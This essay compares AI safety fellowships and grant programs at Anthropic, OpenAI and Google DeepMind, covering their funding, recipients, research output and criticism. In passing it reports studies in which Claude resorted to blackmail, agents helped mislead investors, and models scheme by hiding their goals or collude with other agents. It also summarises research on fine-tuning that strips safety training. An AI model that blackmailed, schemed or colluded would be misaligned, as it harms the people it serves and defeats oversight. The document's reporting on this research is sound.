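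The critic has a better case against *Unsupervised Elicitation*. The method directly improved a model's training, while its benefit for safety depends on whether it works when people can't check the answers. According to Anthropic's own summary, the method can't draw out a skill or preference that isn't already "salient" to the model, and it doesn't work with long inputs. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested this kind of method against three realistic difficulties and found that no technique reliably handled all of them. Canavan and Shrivastava belonged to both MATS and the Anthropic program, a third author came from MATS, and the other two worked at Anthropic. Their study supports the defenders' view of the researchers' motives, since people who didn't care about the safety use would hardly have spent months testing it, but the results also support the critic's doubts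 about the method.

### Do a developer's incentives skew the research?

The argument soon turned to "safetywashing", or presenting work as safety research when it does little for safety. Some defenders took the word as an accusation of bad faith. One of them knew several of the people behind the two papers, was confident that they cared about safety, and thought the simpler explanation was that they might be mistaken. If Anthropic's researchers were knowingly mislabelling their work, some would presumably have quit and said so.

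Another critic replied that a company with billions of dollars at stake rewards some conclusions more than others. Without anyone intending it, the critic argued, sincere people can come to believe what suits their employer, as scientists at a tobacco company might. The critic also gave little weight to the lack of public complaints, partly because Anthropic had asked people to sign non-disclosure agreements, though the company had said it didn't plan to enforce them.

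The defender vouched only for the mentors' sincerity, which doesn't answer this version of the argument. The same defender conceded that junior people hoping for a job might not stand up to a senior researcher, and many fellows hope for a job at Anthropic.

The program's incentives support the critics more than its results do. Anthropic's fellows reported that Claude would blackmail people, that it got worse at easy questions when it thought for longer, and that filtering might not make training data safe. A company that wanted only flattering research would have discouraged all three. But unflattering results can also help a developer that wants to be known for candour or to influence regulation. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to provide "something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026).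 This suggests that the team wanted a dramatic scenario, though it doesn't make the finding false.

Incentives are more likely to affect the choice of questions. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that the original agentic misalignment study treats AI mainly as a threat to companies with legitimate interests, and neglects cases in which a company's interests conflict with the law. A developer that sells agents to businesses has an obvious reason to study threats to those businesses. Three months later, Lynch and colleagues addressed this gap by including a case in which a founder uses an AI agent to mislead investors.

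Much of the other work is useful for both safety and business. Customers don't want agents that blackmail them, and *Model Spec Midtraining* could help any developer control how its product behaves. Anthropic would probably have paid for some of this research without a fellowship. Subliminal learning and the open-source circuit tools are harder to explain by commercial advantage, because competitors can use them just as easily. Comparing the fellows' projects with the proposals Anthropic rejected would be a better test of the critics' argument.

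## What have OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered?

In December 2023, a year before Anthropic announced its Fellows Program, OpenAI offered $10 million to outside researchers working on AI safety. The funding didn't include mentoring, and OpenAI didn't open a mentored safety fellowship until 2026. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to run its own safety fellowship, although some of its safety researchers mentor fellows at MATS.

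### The Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, which it thought might exist within ten years. At the time, developers made models behave well largely by training them on people's judgments of their answers. This may stop working once people can't judge the answers. OpenAI gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody could reliably check for danger.

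The company wanted outsiders to work on the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the company launched a grant program with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. University labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship with a $75,000 stipend and another $75,000 for computing and research. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment. Applications closed on February 18, 2024, nine weeks after the launch, according to Aschenbrenner's *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), a post by one of the OpenAI staff behind the program. UTS's *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a notice for researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, lists the larger projects as lasting one to two years.

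An Anthropic fellow picks from projects that the company's researchers have proposed, then meets one of those researchers every week. Someone with a Fast Grant instead proposed their own project, stayed at their university and answered to their own supervisor. As far as OpenAI's announcement shows, the graduate fellowship also worked this way, so it was not a lab-run fellowship in the sense used here. This arrangement suits a student who already has a good supervisor and a question of their own, but is much less useful to an engineer who is new to research and needs someone at a lab to vouch for them.

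### Whose money it was, and who got it

Soon after the launch, a commenter on an online forum claimed that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI was only publicising and administering the program. The best evidence is OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the 2024 tax filing of the nonprofit that controls the company, which shows contributions of $5.02 million for 2023 and $4,433 for 2024. A $5 million gift from Schmidt would account for nearly all of the 2023 figure and cover half the program. The claim is plausible but unproven, because the main part of the filing doesn't name donors.

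OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of recipients, but tax records provide some of this information. Kindora, a service that helps nonprofits find funders, lists 14 payments from OpenAI's nonprofit for "Superalignment Research" on its page *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| UC Berkeley | $950,000 |
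| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two payments) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

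Kindora dates these payments to 2025, almost certainly by mistake. The grants it lists for 2025 add up to $7,610,333, exactly what the nonprofit reported paying in 2024. The superalignment payments make up nearly two-thirds of that total.

Almost all the money went to universities. The only other recipient was EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. Cornell and Pennsylvania each received exactly the value of a graduate fellowship, so those payments may have supported students, though this is a guess.

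The payments come to $4.93 million, about half of what OpenAI had promised. The nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organisations that year, although individuals could apply and a university in Sydney was advertising the program. Schmidt or OpenAI's business may have paid other recipients directly, or some projects may have received a second instalment later. OpenAI may also have spent less than the full $10 million.

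### What the grants paid for

A Fast Grant supported two of the researchers who wrote *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The paper shows that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's answer. If the answer starts with a refusal, the rest is usually safe too, so training does little to change the later tokens.

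Safety this shallow is easy to lose, even by accident. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, on an ordinary dataset for summarising conversations, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They then repeated the training with a constraint that kept the first five tokens close to what the original model would have written and left later tokens much freer. The share rose to only 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. On a set of maths problems, the model got 37% right with the constraint and 42% without it.

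The constraint also worked well when the researchers deliberately tried to train the safety out of the model, though they warn that future attacks may get around it. Qi and colleagues, who had a grant but no OpenAI mentor, suggest using it in services that let customers fine-tune a company's models, such as OpenAI's.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), which also acknowledges the grants, is closer to the program's central question of whether a model trained on people's checks of easy work can learn to judge work that is too hard for people to check. The researchers used only easy problems to train a "reward model", which scores answers. Another model then wrote several answers to a harder problem, and the reward model picked one.

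In one experiment they tried this on 500 coding questions with a version of Code Llama, an open model. Picking the best of 16 answers raised its score on interview-level questions from 19.4% to 25.8%. A model trained on questions of every difficulty scored 19.9%, though it had only one try at each. The gain was smaller on the harder competition questions, where the score rose from 8.5% to 10%. On a stricter measure, the model solved only three out of 100 of these. The results are encouraging for problems slightly beyond what people can check, but superhuman systems would go much further.

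The smaller awards funded work on similar questions. According to WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models*, Chien-Ju Ho received $133,000 to study when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. Ho's project starts from an analogy with chess, where a weaker player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world-class player, because the world-class player's games rarely reach the positions the weaker player faces.

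### After the Superalignment team

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in mid-2023, it pledged 20% of its computing power to the work over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). By the end of 2024, he was listed as a mentor for Anthropic's first fellows.

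The grants continued after the team ended. *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), a press release from that September, describes a project that Yu Meng of the University of Virginia had not yet started. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have held a second round, and most of the people who had run the first were no longer there.

OpenAI has since announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a global research fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Advancing independent research AI alignment*. This keeps OpenAI further from the researchers than the Fast Grants did, because it is contributing to another organization's fund.

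### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship, its first program of the kind that Anthropic runs, on April 6, 2026. The pilot runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. By the end, each fellow should have produced substantial work, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

OpenAI's priority areas are:

- safety evaluation
- ethics
- robustness
- scalable mitigations
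- privacy-preserving safety methods
- oversight of AI agents
- misuse that could cause severe harm.

The list isn't exhaustive, but it differs a good deal from the 2023 list. It leaves out interpretability and "weak-to-strong generalization" (how strong models learn from weaker supervisors), both prominent in the Fast Grants. Most of the new topics concern systems that companies already sell. OpenAI says it is also interested in future systems, but an applicant in 2026 could reasonably conclude that it most wanted help with current ones.

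The change also fits the access fellows have. They get API credits but can't use OpenAI's internal systems, so they can test whether a released model resists misuse but can't study its internal workings. Anthropic restricted its pilot in much the same way, so the limits aren't a sign that OpenAI takes its fellows less seriously.

OpenAI invited applications from people in computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy and human-computer interaction. It said research ability, technical judgment and the ability to get work done mattered more than credentials, and it asked for references. Successful applicants were due to hear by July 25.

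The announcement promises a monthly stipend but gives no figure, and refers applicants to the application form for details. OpenAI doesn't appear to have named the fellows or said how many there are. In early December 2026 the fellows are a little over halfway through, and nobody can fairly judge the pilot by its results until they finish.

### The dispute over OpenAI's timing

OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media at 12:12 pm. Hours earlier, The New Yorker had published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to The Next Web, they reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and a team working on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most tasks). When they asked to interview staff who work on existential safety, a company representative asked what they meant by the term and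 said, "That's not, like, a thing." On social media, Farrow pointed out the timing of the fellowship.

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026, it also disbanded the 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as the successor to Superalignment.

The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings and had dropped safety from its most significant activities. The 2024 filing partly supports this. Its mission statement says that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity and doesn't mention safety. The form asks for the mission or the most significant activities on a single line, so both complaints may be about the same sentence. But further down, OpenAI describes grants for safety research, a new safety committee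 on its board and its own alignment research, so the filing doesn't show that OpenAI had stopped working on safety.

It is unlikely that OpenAI invented the fellowship in response to the article, because it had already arranged for Constellation to handle enquiries and provide desks, which probably took more than a morning. But it could easily have timed the announcement around the article, since the journalists had been asking it questions and it must have known that an article was coming. The Next Web found no public reply from OpenAI to the article's specific claims.

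A more important criticism is that a fellowship can't do the job of an internal safety team. A team inside the company can study a model before its release and argue for a delay, whereas a fellow has API credits and a mentor. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* notes that fellows usually have no say over product releases, and that OpenAI hasn't explained how their findings would affect its decisions. OpenAI never presented the program as a replacement for the teams it closed, and it still employs safety researchers, including the fellows' mentors. But 20% of OpenAI's computing power would have been a far larger commitment than a few months of stipends.

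### Google DeepMind's student placements and scholarships

Google DeepMind has no obvious program for people who want to work on safety. The closest thing inside the company is a student placement. Google and Google DeepMind take student researchers onto their teams for several months, according to Campus Technology, but these placements cover all of AI, and the companies don't always label the ones that involve safety. A student on a safety team may get much the same experience as an Anthropic fellow, while students on other teams may do no safety work.

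Google DeepMind also pays for education, mostly through universities. Google DeepMind's *Making AI more accessible for the next generation* describes these schemes:

- **Research Ready** gives undergraduates in the UK a summer of research experience in AI or a related field, with financial support and accommodation. It started in 2023 with places for 60 students at six universities, some of them in the United States, and ran at 11 British universities in summer 2026.
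- **Postdoctoral fellowships** support researchers who have finished a PhD in machine learning, computer science, statistics or another relevant science by the time they start.
- **Master's scholarships** have helped hundreds of students since 2017. A related program with the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences aims to support 160 African students by July 2027.

None of these is specifically for safety, and Google DeepMind is unusually uninvolved in the research. Its senior researchers can mentor the postdoctoral fellows, but the company doesn't direct their work, and fellows may study whatever they like. Universities choose the scholarship students, according to Google DeepMind's *Education*, an older version of the same page. Mentors help the students with confidence and general skills but don't advise on research topics.

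The worry that Anthropic might steer safety research towards questions that suit it applies much less to Google DeepMind, which hardly steers its fellows' research at all. But a company that leaves the topic open can't expect much safety research. One of Google DeepMind's three academic fellows in 2022–23, for example, held a post in sustainable AI. A postdoctoral fellow who wanted to study deceptive models could do so, and might even find a mentor, but would have to come up with the topic independently.

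### Google DeepMind's mentors at MATS

Google DeepMind's safety staff direct newcomers' research through MATS. MATS's *Google DeepMind* page describes a stream in London on the risk of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues its own goals while hiding them from the people in charge. Fellows might build a test for this behaviour or check whether a method for catching it works. Mentors include Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on the company's AGI Safety & Alignment team.

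Shortly before the program starts, the mentors circulate a list of projects, each with a main mentor. Fellows read up on the projects and ask questions, then rank them and say whom they would like to work with. The mentors use these preferences to form teams of two or three. They then give guidance once a week and expect fellows to run the experiments and make most of the smaller decisions themselves. Although the program is meant to bring people into safety research, the mentors want fellows who can already program well, train language models and design sound experiments, and who know the main ideas in the field.

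Another Google DeepMind researcher, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, runs a separate stream in the San Francisco Bay Area. It deals with the security of AI agents, according to MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)* page. Fellows might repair faulty security benchmarks, work on defences mathematically proven to hold against a certain range of attacks, or try to specify precisely what an agent must never do, using methods from robotics. Dvijotham asks for programming experience and some mathematical maturity. Experience with benchmarks or formal methods is a bonus.

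As with Anthropic's stream at MATS, the daily work is much like that of a lab-run fellowship, but Google DeepMind doesn't have to run admissions or pay the fellows. The company gets help with its researchers' questions and a chance to assess possible recruits, and contributes little more than its mentors' time. But it has less control over how many fellows there are and who gets in.

### A $10 million call for research on groups of agents

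In June 2026 Google DeepMind joined a funding call much like OpenAI's from 2023. It offers up to $10 million, and Eric Schmidt's philanthropy is again involved. The other partners are the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. They haven't said how much each is contributing.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) invites proposals for research on how many AI agents with different owners interact. Most safety tests examine one model at a time, but agents that behave well alone might collude or set off an unintended burst of trading. The call covers four areas: realistic environments for testing groups of agents, the science of how such groups behave, systems that let agents identify and trust one another, and ways to monitor and control large numbers of them.

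According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants could request up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million, for one to two years. The money would cover ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000. Companies can't lead a project, and independent researchers need a nonprofit to handle the money. A grant can pay for doctoral students, but the call offers no mentoring. Applications closed on August 8, and the partners planned to announce the awards in the autumn.

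Schmidt Sciences manages the process, so Google DeepMind has less control than OpenAI had over the Fast Grants. Google DeepMind still helped to set the questions and wrote one of the three papers behind the call. But the reviewers also ask whether companies pursuing their commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI don't list any such test for their fellows' projects. The test would have ruled out some of the work that critics of Anthropic's program complained about.
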